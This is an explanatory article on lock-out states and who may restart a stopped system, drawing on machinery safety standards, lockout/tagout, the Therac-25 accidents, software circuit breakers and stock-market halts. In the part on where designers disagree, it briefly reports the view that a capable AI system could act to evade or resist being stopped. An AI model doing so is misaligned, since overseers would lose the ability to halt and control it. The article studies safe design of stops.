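# Lock-out states that require an explicit reset: when automated systems should suspend themselves and who may restart them

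## What a lock-out state is

A lock-out state is a stopped condition that an automated system cannot leave by itself and that its current user cannot cancel. It ends when an authorized person deliberately resets the system, though the most severe lock-outs are permanent. Boilers and industrial machines have lock-outs, as do bank cards, which stop working after too many wrong PINs. Lock-outs matter in more settings now that software acts without a person approving each step. Lawmakers have begun to write stop requirements for AI systems, but they have given far more thought to how a stop begins than to how it ends.

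Suppose a conveyor belt in a packing hall has a hinged guard over its rollers. Opening the guard opens a switch, and the controller then stops the motor. The worker at the belt is the current user. A shift supervisor holds the key that resets the controller. She is the operator, which here means a responsible person who is neither the current user nor the system. (Factories often use "operator" for the worker at the machine.) Teamsters' *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, a union fact sheet citing data from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists conveyors, printing presses and packaging equipment as the machines whose users have the most accidents.

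### The states and the moves between them

The conveyor passes through five states: running, tripped, locked out, reset and running again. Four moves connect them.

| Move | On the conveyor | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Running to tripped | The guard opens and the controller stops the motor | The system |
| Tripped to locked out | The controller latches the stop, so that closing the guard no longer has any effect | The system |
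| Locked out to reset | With the guard closed, the supervisor turns her key | Only the operator |
| Reset to running again | Someone presses the start button | The current user or the operator |

A trip is an automatic stop caused by a measured condition crossing a limit, in this case the position of the guard. Latching a stop means keeping it in force after that condition has cleared. On many machines the trip and the latch happen at the same instant, but a designer can put other steps between them, as in burner controls that allow a few attempts at relighting before locking out.

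The table contains no move from locked out directly to running. If the worker closes the guard and presses start, the belt does not move. Turning the supervisor's key only makes the start button work again. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the international standard on emergency stops, diagrams the same sequence and notes only that the machinery "can be restarted" after the reset. SICK's *Restart interlock*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, gives the usual name for the part of the control system that enforces this. Reset and start are separate because whoever turns the key has dealt with the cause of the stop but may not be able to see the whole belt, and requiring a second step gives somebody time to look.

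### Four grades of hold

How firmly a stop holds depends on who can end it. The weakest kind ends automatically, so the belt stops when the guard opens and restarts when the guard closes. That may be acceptable for a small flap, but if the guard is the size of a door, a colleague could close it with someone still inside. ABB's *SF_OutControl*, the documentation for a piece of safety software, quotes ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, as allowing an automatic restart "only if a hazardous situation cannot exist".

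A firmer stop stays in place until the current user clears it. After the guard closes, the belt stays still until the worker presses a reset button on the panel and then presses start. The reset button is an in-session override, a way for the current user or the system itself to cancel the stop and carry on within the same session. It forces a pause and a conscious act, which is probably enough for many conveyors. It also leaves the decision with the person who has the most immediate reason to want the belt moving. The choice between manual and automatic reset can be a single setting. For example, ABB's software block for lockable guards has a separate input for automatic reset.

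With an operator-only reset, the worker has to fetch the supervisor. A commercial example is the *C-5 Latching Lockout Module*, which monitors a boiler's electronic ignition. After a flame failure, the boiler stays shut down until an on-site operator resets it by hand. The maker's description mentions no key or password, so apparently anyone in the boiler room can reset it. This is a weaker test of authority than the supervisor's key, but it does prevent remote resets.

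The last kind of stop is an irreversible suspension, which nobody can clear. The conveyor's controller would have to destroy something the belt needs. For instance, it could erase its own program and block any other from loading, so that the company could run a belt there again only with a different controller. Few people would build a conveyor like that, but somebody might want such a stop for a system when returning it to service is itself the danger.

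Strictly speaking, only the operator-only stop and the irreversible stop are lock-outs. Manufacturers use the word more loosely, often for stops that anyone standing next to the equipment can clear.

### Volatile and non-volatile lock-out

A controller must store its lock-out state, and the kind of memory it uses determines whether switching the power off and on clears the stop. A volatile lock-out is stored in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The *F3SJ-A User's Manual*, which covers a safety sensor for machinery, gives two ways to clear a lock-out once its cause has gone. The user can cycle the power, or can hold the reset line open or near zero volts for at least 300 milliseconds and then apply 9 to 24 volts again. After a communication or wiring error the reset line does not work, so the user has to cycle the power.

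A non-volatile lock-out survives a loss of power. The C-5 module stores its latch in EEPROM, memory that keeps its contents without electricity, so that nobody can restart the boiler remotely by cycling the power. The term is common in burner controls. The *User Manual LMS14* (2015) uses it for the state that follows a safety shutdown once the permitted restarts have failed.

A volatile latch can lower the grade of hold without anyone noticing. If the conveyor's controller loses its lock-out when it loses power, a worker who can reach the main switch can turn it off and on, and the belt will be ready to start without the supervisor's key. The current user can then clear a stop that the designer meant only the operator to clear. In software, restarting a process or opening a new session can clear a lock-out in the same way.

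Whether a lock-out survives a power failure is a separate question from whether a machine restarts by itself when the power returns. SLAC's *Machine Safeguarding Anti-restart Device Requirements* (2021), from a US physics laboratory, describes a device for workshop machines that trips when the power fails and needs a manual reset after it returns. A conveyor with such a device and a volatile latch will not start by itself after a blackout, but the blackout will still erase the lock-out that was set when the guard was opened. The drawback of non-volatile storage is that rebooting cannot clear a latch set by an electrical glitch, so someone with authority has to come and reset it.

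### Four things people confuse with a lock-out

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current emergency stop standard, defines an emergency stop (the big red button) by its purpose, which is to avert or reduce a hazard, and by how it begins, with a single human action. A lock-out is defined by how the stop ends. The two overlap because ISO also requires an emergency stop to hold until a person deliberately resets it. But the standard doesn't specify that person's rank, and the worker who pressed the button can normally release it himself. An ordinary emergency stop therefore latches without being a lock-out in the strict sense.

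An automatic trip can also stop a system. TTE Training's *Shutdown systems and alarms Notes*, written for process plant technicians, describe systems that trip all or part of a plant when critical process variables reach a potentially dangerous condition. That description doesn't cover what happens once the pressure or temperature returns to normal. Some trips clear themselves, while others lead to a lock-out.

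"Kill switch" is even vaguer, and can refer to any means of halting a running system from outside it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that the phrase makes stopping sound like a matter of building a reliable off-switch, when much of the difficulty lies in deciding who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it, and who is responsible if the stop fails or was wrongful. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. A law can therefore require a kill switch without specifying how hard the stop must be to undo, which would allow even a stop that the AI system's own user cancels a minute later.

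Lockout/tagout is the most likely of the four to mislead, because it shares the word "lockout". It is the practice of putting padlocks on a machine's energy sources before anyone services it, and OSHA rule 1910.147 makes it a legal duty in the United States. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* defines lockout as placing a lock or similar device on an "energy isolating device", which physically prevents energy from getting through, such as a disconnect switch or a line valve. Push buttons and selector switches do not count. J. J. Keller's *Does activating an emergency stop button or turning off a machine* (2025), an answer from a compliance publisher, explains that an emergency stop generally interrupts a circuit without isolating the energy. The same reasoning applies to the conveyor's guard switch and to any latch inside its controller.

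A mechanic who opens the conveyor to replace a roller finds it already in a lock-out state, but he still has to lock out its power himself. He shuts the machine down, opens the disconnect switch and hangs his own padlock on it. Then he releases any stored energy, such as tension in the belt, and checks that the machine is isolated before he reaches in. OSHA's rule covers servicing, including clearing jams, but not most normal production. It exempts minor, routine servicing that workers do under other effective protection. If the switch cannot take a lock, the mechanic attaches a warning tag, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

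The release procedure is the part most relevant to lock-out states. Before the machine restarts, authorised workers inspect the area and check that everyone is clear, and then each employee removes their own lock. When a crew works on one machine, each member adds a personal lock to a shared box or hasp, and the machine cannot restart until the last lock is removed. If someone has left with the key, the employer may remove the lock only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the person is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure they know the lock has been removed before they resume work there. This procedure gives control over the restart to the workers at risk, rather than to a supervisor with a key.

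### How the machine comes to rest

The grade of hold leaves open how the belt comes to a halt in the first place. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. The motor coasts down or a mechanical device stops it, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains, and Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.
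- Category 1 is a controlled stop followed by a power cut. The motor slows along a set ramp and loses its power at standstill.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power kept on. The motor slows in the same way, and the drive then monitors its position while it stands still.

On a short, level conveyor, category 0 will usually do. A long, heavy belt may stop sooner under category 1, which uses the motor to slow it instead of letting it coast. A sloping belt loaded with crates could run backwards once the motor loses power, unless it has a brake. Category 2 would hold that belt in place, but it leaves the motor powered, so only the control system keeps it from turning. ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. In principle a designer can combine any category with any grade of hold, since the category describes only the first seconds of the stop.

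### Where designers part

Most disagreements about lock-outs come down to four questions.

1. Is stopping safe? A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, and a conveyor standing still is one. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent within reach. Even an escalator is less simple than it looks, because a sudden stop can injure the people riding on it, as Perez points out. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", and Perez's complaint is that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to tell what such a state would be.

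2. What do false trips cost? A spurious trip is a trip when no hazard was present, and its cost shows up in availability, the share of time during which the system is able to do its work. Say a loose guard switch trips the conveyor twice a day although nobody has touched the guard. If the worker can reset it in three minutes, the belt loses six minutes in twenty-four hours and its availability is about 99.6%. If the supervisor takes forty-five minutes to arrive, the belt loses an hour and a half and availability falls to 93.75%. The second arrangement also gives the worker a strong motive to bypass the switch, that is, to disable it so that work can go on.

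3. Who may reset? The worker at the belt knows what happened and wants to get on. The supervisor is under less pressure to restart at once but may know nothing beyond what the worker tells her. Under lockout/tagout the decision goes to whoever is exposed to the hazard, an option that presupposes that this person is present and can act. An AI agent working through the internet may expose people who have no idea that it exists.

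4. Can anyone trigger or undo the stop improperly? The easier a stop is to trigger, the easier it is to misuse, and an escalator button that any passer-by may press is also one that any passer-by may press for no reason. On the way out, the worker can tape a spare magnet over a magnetic guard switch, or copy the supervisor's key. Perez adds a possibility that no conveyor presents: a sufficiently capable AI system could itself act to evade the stop or resist it.

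## The case for holding every stop until a person resets it

Engineers who design protective systems for machines, chemical plants and reactors mostly start from the view that whatever the system stops should stay stopped until a person decides otherwise. Their reason is that a trip shows that a measured value crossed a limit, but not why. When the value returns to normal, the cause may be gone, or it may still be there but no longer visible.

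A stop often removes its own trigger, so the underlying cause may go unnoticed. Guidance for process plants from the international electrical standards body (IEC, 2003) gives the example of a system that shuts a reactor's inlet valves when the pressure gets too high. Suppose the pressure rose because a cooling-water valve had stuck. Shutting the inlets brings the pressure back to normal, but the cooling valve is still stuck. A controller that restarted on a normal reading would open the inlets and send the pressure up again. An overheated motor similarly cools down once it stops. With a loose connection, the fault itself comes and goes. If a bad wire gives a good reading nine times out of ten, one good reading after a trip is weak evidence that anybody has fixed it.

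The other reason to hold every stop is to protect the person who investigates it. If the conveyor in the packing hall has stopped because a carton jammed in front of a sensor, that person will pull the carton out, which clears the signal. With an automatic restart, the belt would start while their hand was still between the rollers.

Engineers weigh these risks against the work lost while waiting for a person to reset the machine, which on many machines is a few minutes' worth. The comparison favors waiting only if the machine is safe while stopped, which machinery engineers can usually assume.

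### How the emergency-stop rules tightened

The 2006 edition of ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, lists two notable changes from the 1996 text. Resetting has to be manual, and the device has to latch mechanically, so that a pressed button stays down until someone releases it. This also holds the stop through a power cut, which a latch in volatile memory cannot do. Until the manual reset, no start command, whether "intended, unintended or unexpected", may affect the operations that the button stopped.

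The same edition requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering its effects. They are meant to press it quickly and do the thinking afterwards, at the reset. The strict reset rule is also less of a burden because people should seldom need the button. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace guards and other safeguards, so a machine that needs its emergency stop every day probably has something else wrong with it.

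The 2015 edition gives more detail about the reset. According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide that quotes the text at length, a person must reset the function intentionally by releasing an emergency stop device. The machine's instructions must also tell users to check the machinery for the cause of the stop before releasing the device. This requirement covers only what the instructions say, so the device can still be released without an inspection.

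In *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine, does it have*, Pilz, a maker of safety controls, answers a customer who asks whether one control center can reset an emergency stop for a line of several machines. Pilz says that the stop can be released only at the device where it was triggered, and only after someone has safely removed the hazard. This rules out remote resets and sends a person back to the place where somebody saw trouble. If that person cannot see the whole affected area from the button, the designer can add more reset devices. Releasing the button may prepare the machine for a restart but may not start it. Pilz cites the EU's Machinery Directive, which allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose.

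The 2015 edition does not tighten control over who may reset a stop. A button that needs a key to release would be the simplest way to reserve the reset to a supervisor, but ISO now advises against such buttons because a key left in one could injure the hand of the next person to hit it in an emergency. IDEC points out that the standard does not require any measure to prevent an unintended reset, and recommends padlocks instead of keys. Each worker who enters the machine hangs a personal lock on the pressed button, and nobody else can release it. IDEC sells buttons of this kind, so it has an interest in recommending them, but lockout/tagout uses the same idea.

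### What makes a reset count as deliberate

When a guard or light curtain stops a machine, there is no red button to pull back out. The control-system standard ISO 13849-1 covers this case. The stop has to last until conditions are safe for restarting. After that, restoring the safeguard can cancel the stop, unless the risk assessment calls for a manual reset as well. A manual reset has to meet several conditions, which on the conveyor would work out as follows:

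- The reset has its own hand-operated device, separate from the start button and part of the safety-related control system.
- It works only while every safeguard is in working order, so the supervisor's key does nothing if the guard is still open.
- It moves nothing by itself and only enables the separate start command.
- The device sits outside the danger zone, where the person using it has a good view and can check that nobody is inside.
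- The controller accepts the reset when the person lets go of the button, not when they press it.

The last condition prevents a stuck signal from triggering a reset. If a contact welds shut or a wire shorts, the controller receives the same signal as when someone presses the button. This fault would reset a controller that acted on the press, but not one that waits for the release, because the signal would have to come on and then go off again. The standard also requires the reset circuit to be reliable enough not to weaken the protection it belongs to.

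Some danger zones are too large or too cluttered to see from one spot. One solution in ISO 13849-1 is to require two buttons. A person presses the first inside the zone, walks out, and presses the second near the safeguard within a limited time. The controller accepts a start command only after this sequence. A well-placed first button makes the person walk through the part of the zone that can't be seen from outside.

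Products don't always follow these rules by default. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes ready-made emergency-stop software that resets when someone presses the reset button, although Schneider Electric acknowledges that ISO 13849-1 specifies resetting when the button is released. The software can also either block a restart or allow an automatic one after someone releases the emergency stop. Schneider Electric leaves that choice to the designer's risk analysis and warns that an additional start command may be necessary.

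### Robots and the protective stop

The case for holding every stop is weaker where robots share a floor with people, because a person may walk into a robot's area dozens of times in a shift, and a manual reset after each visit would constantly interrupt the work. Designers therefore distinguish the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a laser scanner triggers. Under the general rule in ISO 13849-1, a protective stop may end automatically when the person leaves, if the risk assessment supports it.

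This exception fits the engineers' reasoning better than it may seem to. A scanner that covers the whole floor around the robot detects whether anyone is there, so when its signal clears, the reason for the stop has gone. A light curtain across a doorway detects only that something has crossed it. A person who has stepped through is inside the cell even though the curtain is clear, so that arrangement needs a manual reset. Somebody presses an emergency stop for a reason that the robot may be unable to measure, so no change in the sensor readings can show that the reason has passed.

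ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, is the current standard for industrial robots. It covers emergency, protective and normal stops, and it changed the provisions on restart interlocks and resets. According to a technical article by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the normal stop is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers use the emergency stop for routine pauses, they will also release it many times a week when nothing is wrong, and the inspection before release will become a formality.

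### Process plants and reactors

A large chemical plant has a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when the ordinary controls have failed to keep it within limits. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the standard for these systems, requires the system to hold the process in its safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the plant's own safety specification directs otherwise. (IEC published a newer edition, *Functional safety*, in 2016.) According to the accompanying guidance, the reset is needed because it could be hazardous for the process to restart immediately after someone corrects the condition that tripped the system. IEC advises engineers to analyze each protective function separately to decide how its reset should work, but says that restarting should normally require a manual action. Some plants use an electronic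 reset switch on the control panel or in the field, and others use solenoid valves with latching handles.

The clause about the safety specification allows an automatic restart only if the designer writes it into that specification, which other engineers will use to check the finished system. Otherwise, the stop holds until a person resets it.

The IEC rules are less strict about faults that the safety system detects in its own parts. If the equipment can tolerate the fault, the plant may keep running safely during the repair, provided technicians finish within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. Process engineers therefore do not stop the plant for every sign of a fault. They are stricter about restarting after a trip, when a measured value has already gone outside its allowed range.

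IEEE 603, the American standard for reactor safety systems, requires that a protective action run to completion once it has begun, and that an operator act deliberately to return the safety systems to normal. The 1991 edition is binding in the United States because federal regulations incorporate it by reference, as explained in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety*. The idea that a protective action should be completed dates back at least to the 1971 standard IEEE 279, quoted in NRC (1999), which included the "initiation and completion" of the action in its definition of a protective function.

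Completion matters because many of these actions are sequences. The NRC's examples include containment isolation, core spray and safety injection, which pumps water into the reactor's cooling system. If falling pressure starts the injection, the incoming water may raise the pressure again. A system that only followed the current signal could then turn off its pumps while the leak that caused the fall was still open. This is the same problem as with the stuck cooling valve, except that here the latch keeps equipment running. A reactor's protective system holds whatever state its designers judged to be safe, which can include pumps at full power.

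### The Therac-25 accidents

The accidents most relevant to this argument involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987, using lawsuits, regulators' files and letters. Eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada.

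The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the radiation. A rotating turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient without passing through the target and filter. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of the same checks.

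After detecting an error, the machine could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete system reset. After a "treatment pause", the technician could press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. She could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment and required a reset. Leveson and Turner call the technician the operator, but here she was the current user, and the P key was an in-session override.

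She had little information to help her decide whether to press it. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operators' manual did not explain the numbers. Malfunctions were very frequent, and most did not affect patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. A technician involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the stops. She understood an overdose to be virtually impossible because her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms."

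In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose" and a treatment pause. The technician pressed P, which was standard procedure, and the same thing happened. After four such attempts the machine suspended the treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200 rads.

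In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a technician typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table to find help when the second exposure hit him. The technician could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died from complications of the overdose five months later.

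The display in Tyler was wrong because the intense beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, which made them read low. On the console, a massive overdose looked like a treatment that had barely begun, so it was sensible for the operator to press P to deliver the rest. The accident is an especially clear example of why engineers distrust a restart based on what the instruments show after a trip.

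Regulators saw the pause as a problem before the Tyler accidents. In November 1985, after a report on the Hamilton case, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, which would have removed the option to continue with the P key. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. After Tyler, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demanded a plan of corrections. AECL still hoped to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions, but the FDA regarded these as safety interlocks and insisted that they suspend the treatment. In the final plan of July 1987, every interruption from the dose-measuring system suspended the treatment, and technicians had to re-enter all the settings before restarting.

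### How far the accidents support latching

The record supports a weaker claim than the conclusion that the P key injured the patients and that a compulsory reset would have saved them.

| Accident | What happened after the first exposure | Would a compulsory reset have reduced the dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | No printout survives; a physicist estimated one or two doses | Unknown |
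| Hamilton, July 1985 | The technician pressed P four times | Probably |
| Yakima, December 1985 | The sequence is unclear | Unknown |
| Tyler, March 1986 | The technician pressed P once | Yes, but the first exposure may have been fatal |
| Tyler, April 1986 | The technician went straight to the patient | No |
| Yakima, January 1987 | The technician pressed P once | Yes, perhaps by half |

The second Tyler patient is the clearest counterexample, because nobody pressed P and he still died three weeks later from a single exposure. In the second Yakima accident, AECL estimated that one exposure delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 from two. Without the P key, he would still have received around fifty times the prescribed 86 rads. A latch acts after a trip, and on this machine most of the harm could occur in the fraction of a second before it.

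Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" and put more weight on AECL's confidence in its software, the missing hardware interlocks, unrealistic risk assessments and poor follow-up of reported accidents. A reset rule would not have fixed the software bugs at Tyler or Yakima. The Tyler overdoses came from a timing error. If a technician changed the beam type and finished editing within about eight seconds, part of the software never registered the change. At Yakima in 1987, a counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and on those passes the software skipped its check of the turntable.

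The Therac-20, an older machine, provides something close to a controlled comparison. It had the same software error that was behind the Tyler deaths, but it also had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, students practicing on a Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers, up to three times a week when a new class began. No patients were hurt, which suggests that the hardware interlocks mattered far more than the choice between a pause and a suspend. The case also shows that a latched stop can achieve little by itself. A blown fuse stops the machine until someone replaces it, yet these failures had occurred since the center acquired the machine, and its physicist traced them to the software only after hearing about Tyler.

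After a Therac-25 suspend, the technician could reset the system herself. This took more effort than resuming from a pause but did not require anyone else's agreement, so the suspend was not a lock-out in the strict sense. AECL's first correction plan, in June 1986, proposed a new circuit that would shut off the beam after a single high pulse and that only administrative staff could reset.

Requiring somebody else to reset the machines might not have been enough either, because people did inspect them and found nothing. When the Hamilton machine finally suspended treatment, the hospital called a service technician, who found no fault, and the hospital treated six more patients on it that day. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and an independent firm ruled out an electrical problem. The hospital put the machine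 back into service on April 7, and the second patient received his overdose on April 11.

After the second accident at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. He worked with the technician, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be. Under the emergency-stop rule, people are supposed to look for the cause before they release the button. People at Tyler had looked after the first accident and found nothing. To protect the next patient, someone must also be able to keep the machine off when the search finds no cause.

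## The case for automatic recovery

Engineers who run websites, payment systems and cloud services usually want a stopped system to recover on its own, because they expect most faults to pass. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, lists slow connections, time-outs and overloaded resources as common faults that typically correct themselves after a short time. Power companies make a similar assumption when they let a line that tripped in a storm switch itself back on.

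Manual restarts are slow. If a database trips at three in the morning, somebody has to wake up, log in, work out what happened and decide whether a restart is safe. The service stays down until that person has finished, even if the fault lasted only twenty seconds. The outage can also spread further than a stopped conveyor in a packing hall, because thousands of shops may depend on one payment service. Restarting software too early usually causes another error message rather than an injury.

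### What waiting for a person costs

A service's downtime over a year is the number of trips multiplied by the time each takes to clear. Its availability is one minus the fraction of the year's 8,760 hours that it is down. Suppose a service trips twenty times a year, and each trip takes 30 seconds to clear automatically or two hours if a person clears it.

| How the twenty trips end | Time lost in a year | Availability |
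|---|---|---|
| All automatically | 10 minutes | 99.998% |
| Eighteen automatically, two by a person | 4 hours 9 minutes | 99.95% |
| All by a person | 40 hours | 99.5% |

The gap grows when services depend on each other. If a website needs ten such services and fails whenever any of them is down, it would be down for 400 hours a year with manual resets and 100 minutes with automatic recovery, assuming the outages never coincide.

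This calculation assumes that every restart is harmless. Automatic recovery saves the single service 39 hours and 50 minutes of downtime a year. If one restart a year went wrong, automation would still reduce total downtime unless that mistake caused almost forty extra hours of it. Few mistakes at an online shop would cause that much. For a machine that can kill somebody, hours of downtime are the wrong measure of harm, so the calculation is not enough to decide whether the machine should restart automatically.

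### The software circuit breaker

A household circuit breaker stays off until somebody switches it back on. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, considers this reasonable for buildings but points out that a software breaker can itself detect whether the thing it protects is working again. He credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the software circuit breaker.

Suppose an online shop sends card payments to an outside payment service. The shop's programmers put a breaker between the two that trips after five failures and then waits 30 seconds. Its states are named after those of an electrical circuit, where current flows when the circuit is closed, so "closed" means running and "open" means stopped.

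1. Closed: Payments go through as normal while the breaker counts failures. The payment service crashes, five requests time out, and the breaker opens.
2. Open: Every new request fails immediately, without reaching the payment service. A 30-second timer starts.
3. Half-open: When the timer runs out, the breaker lets one real request through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and resets its failure count to zero. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another 30 seconds.

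Failing immediately protects the shop as well as the payment service. Requests waiting for an answer hold memory and database connections, and if enough pile up, unrelated parts of the shop can fail too. While the breaker is open, the shop can queue card payments and process them later.

Programmers can adjust most of this. Microsoft's version counts only the failures within a set period, so a few errors scattered over a day don't trip the breaker. It also lets a limited number of trial requests through and can require several successes in a row, because a service that has only just recovered may collapse again under full traffic. The breaker goes on blocking requests after the fault has gone if the waiting time is too long, and flips back and forth if it is too short. One solution is to wait a few seconds at first and then a few minutes if the fault persists. Fowler suggests different thresholds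 for different errors, such as ten time-outs but only three failed connections.

The trial request partly addresses the machinery engineers' objection that a stop can make a sensor reading look normal while the cause is still there. A software breaker retries the operation that failed instead of relying on such a reading, and if the retry fails, one customer sees an error message. The controller of the reactor with the stuck cooling valve could run the same test only by opening the inlets and risking another rise in pressure.

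A service with an intermittent fault can still pass the trial, and the breaker will then close even though the fault remains. If the service fails one request in ten, a single trial request will succeed 90% of the time, and three in a row will all succeed 73% of the time.

Even in this design, people keep some control. Microsoft recommends a manual reset for services whose recovery time varies a lot, and lets an administrator force the breaker open. Fowler wants the software to log every change of state, since a breaker's behavior is often a sign of deeper trouble. Without that log, a fault that opens the breaker for a minute every night could go unnoticed for months.

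### Programs that restart other programs

A circuit breaker keeps requests away from a failed program but doesn't repair it. That is often the job of a process supervisor, which watches other programs and restarts the ones that stop. *Pod Lifecycle* describes how this works in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. After a first crash, the supervisor tries to restart the program immediately. If the program keeps crashing, the supervisor waits 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, doubling the delay up to five minutes. Once the program has run for ten minutes without problems, the delay resets.

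Kubernetes' *KEP-4603*, a proposal for adjusting the delays, explains that they protect the supervisor, because a program that crashes and restarts too quickly could starve it of resources. The delays follow the same schedule whatever caused the crash. A program that briefly lost its network connection will probably work on the next attempt, but one with a missing configuration file will fail every time. Under the default setting, the supervisor will keep restarting it, nearly 300 times a day once the delay reaches five minutes. Kubernetes displays the status "CrashLoopBackOff" for such a program, but somebody has to read that status and fix the file. A sample listing in the Kubernetes documentation shows a program with this status that had restarted 200 times in two days and nine hours.

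Developers can tell the supervisor to restart a program only after certain errors, or never. In recent versions of Kubernetes, a program can report a code as it exits, and the supervisor restarts it only if the code is on a list. This separates faults that a restart may fix from those it can't, provided the developers have anticipated them. These settings have the same weakness as a volatile latch, though, so it would be a mistake to use them as a lock-out. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the supervisor can lose its record of what has happened, for instance when it restarts itself, and may then run a program that was supposed to stay stopped.

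### Trading halts that end on a timer

Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far. The US rules, as explained in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), measure the day's fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from its previous close:

- At 7% (Level 1), trading halts for at least 15 minutes.
- At 13% (Level 2), trading halts for at least 15 minutes again.
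- At 20% (Level 3), trading halts for the rest of the day.

The first two levels apply only until 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day. After these halts, trading resumes through auctions. On the NYSE itself, designated trading firms sometimes run the auctions by hand, so a halt may last a little longer than 15 minutes. After a Level 3 halt, trading resumes at the usual time on the next trading day. Even this halt is not a lock-out, because nobody has to establish why prices fell or certify that the cause has gone.

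A timer makes sense here because the halt is meant to give people time to think. No one can certify that a market has finished falling, and an exchange that waited for certification would leave investors unable to sell for an unknown period. Choosing the length and trigger of the halt is harder. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), in which the US securities regulator made the current rules permanent, describes several revisions. The first rules, adopted after the crash of October 1987, set halts of one and two hours. The first market-wide halt came in October 1997, after a fall of 4.5%. When trading resumed 30 minutes later, prices fell again until they hit the second trigger at 7%.

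The present rules had their first real test in March 2020, when Level 1 halts stopped trading on four days. On each day the index fell further after trading resumed, to between 8% and just over 12% below the previous close. NYSE concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence for this inconclusive, partly because three of the four halts came at the start of the day, which left no earlier trading for comparison. Prices also usually swing less as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. The SEC did find that the halts worked as designed and did no apparent harm.

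China's experience was much worse. Its breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, a rise or fall of 5% in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and one of 7% closed the markets for the rest of the day. On January 7, the index hit the 5% trigger soon after the opening. When trading resumed, the index took one minute to reach 7%, the German broadcaster DW reported. The markets had been open for less than half an hour when they closed early for the second time that week. China's securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

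Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts and investors considered the trigger levels too low and too close together. The regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but acknowledged that its negative effects had outweighed its positive ones.

A likely reason is that traders rush to sell before a halt traps them, pushing prices toward the trigger. Researchers call this the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited evidence from China that selling pressure rose as the market approached the 7% limit, and suggested raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10%. A later study by US exchanges and industry advisers found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. The index had fallen past the first trigger and settled before the second, at levels that didn't seem tied to either. The study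 had too little data to draw a conclusion about the 20% level.

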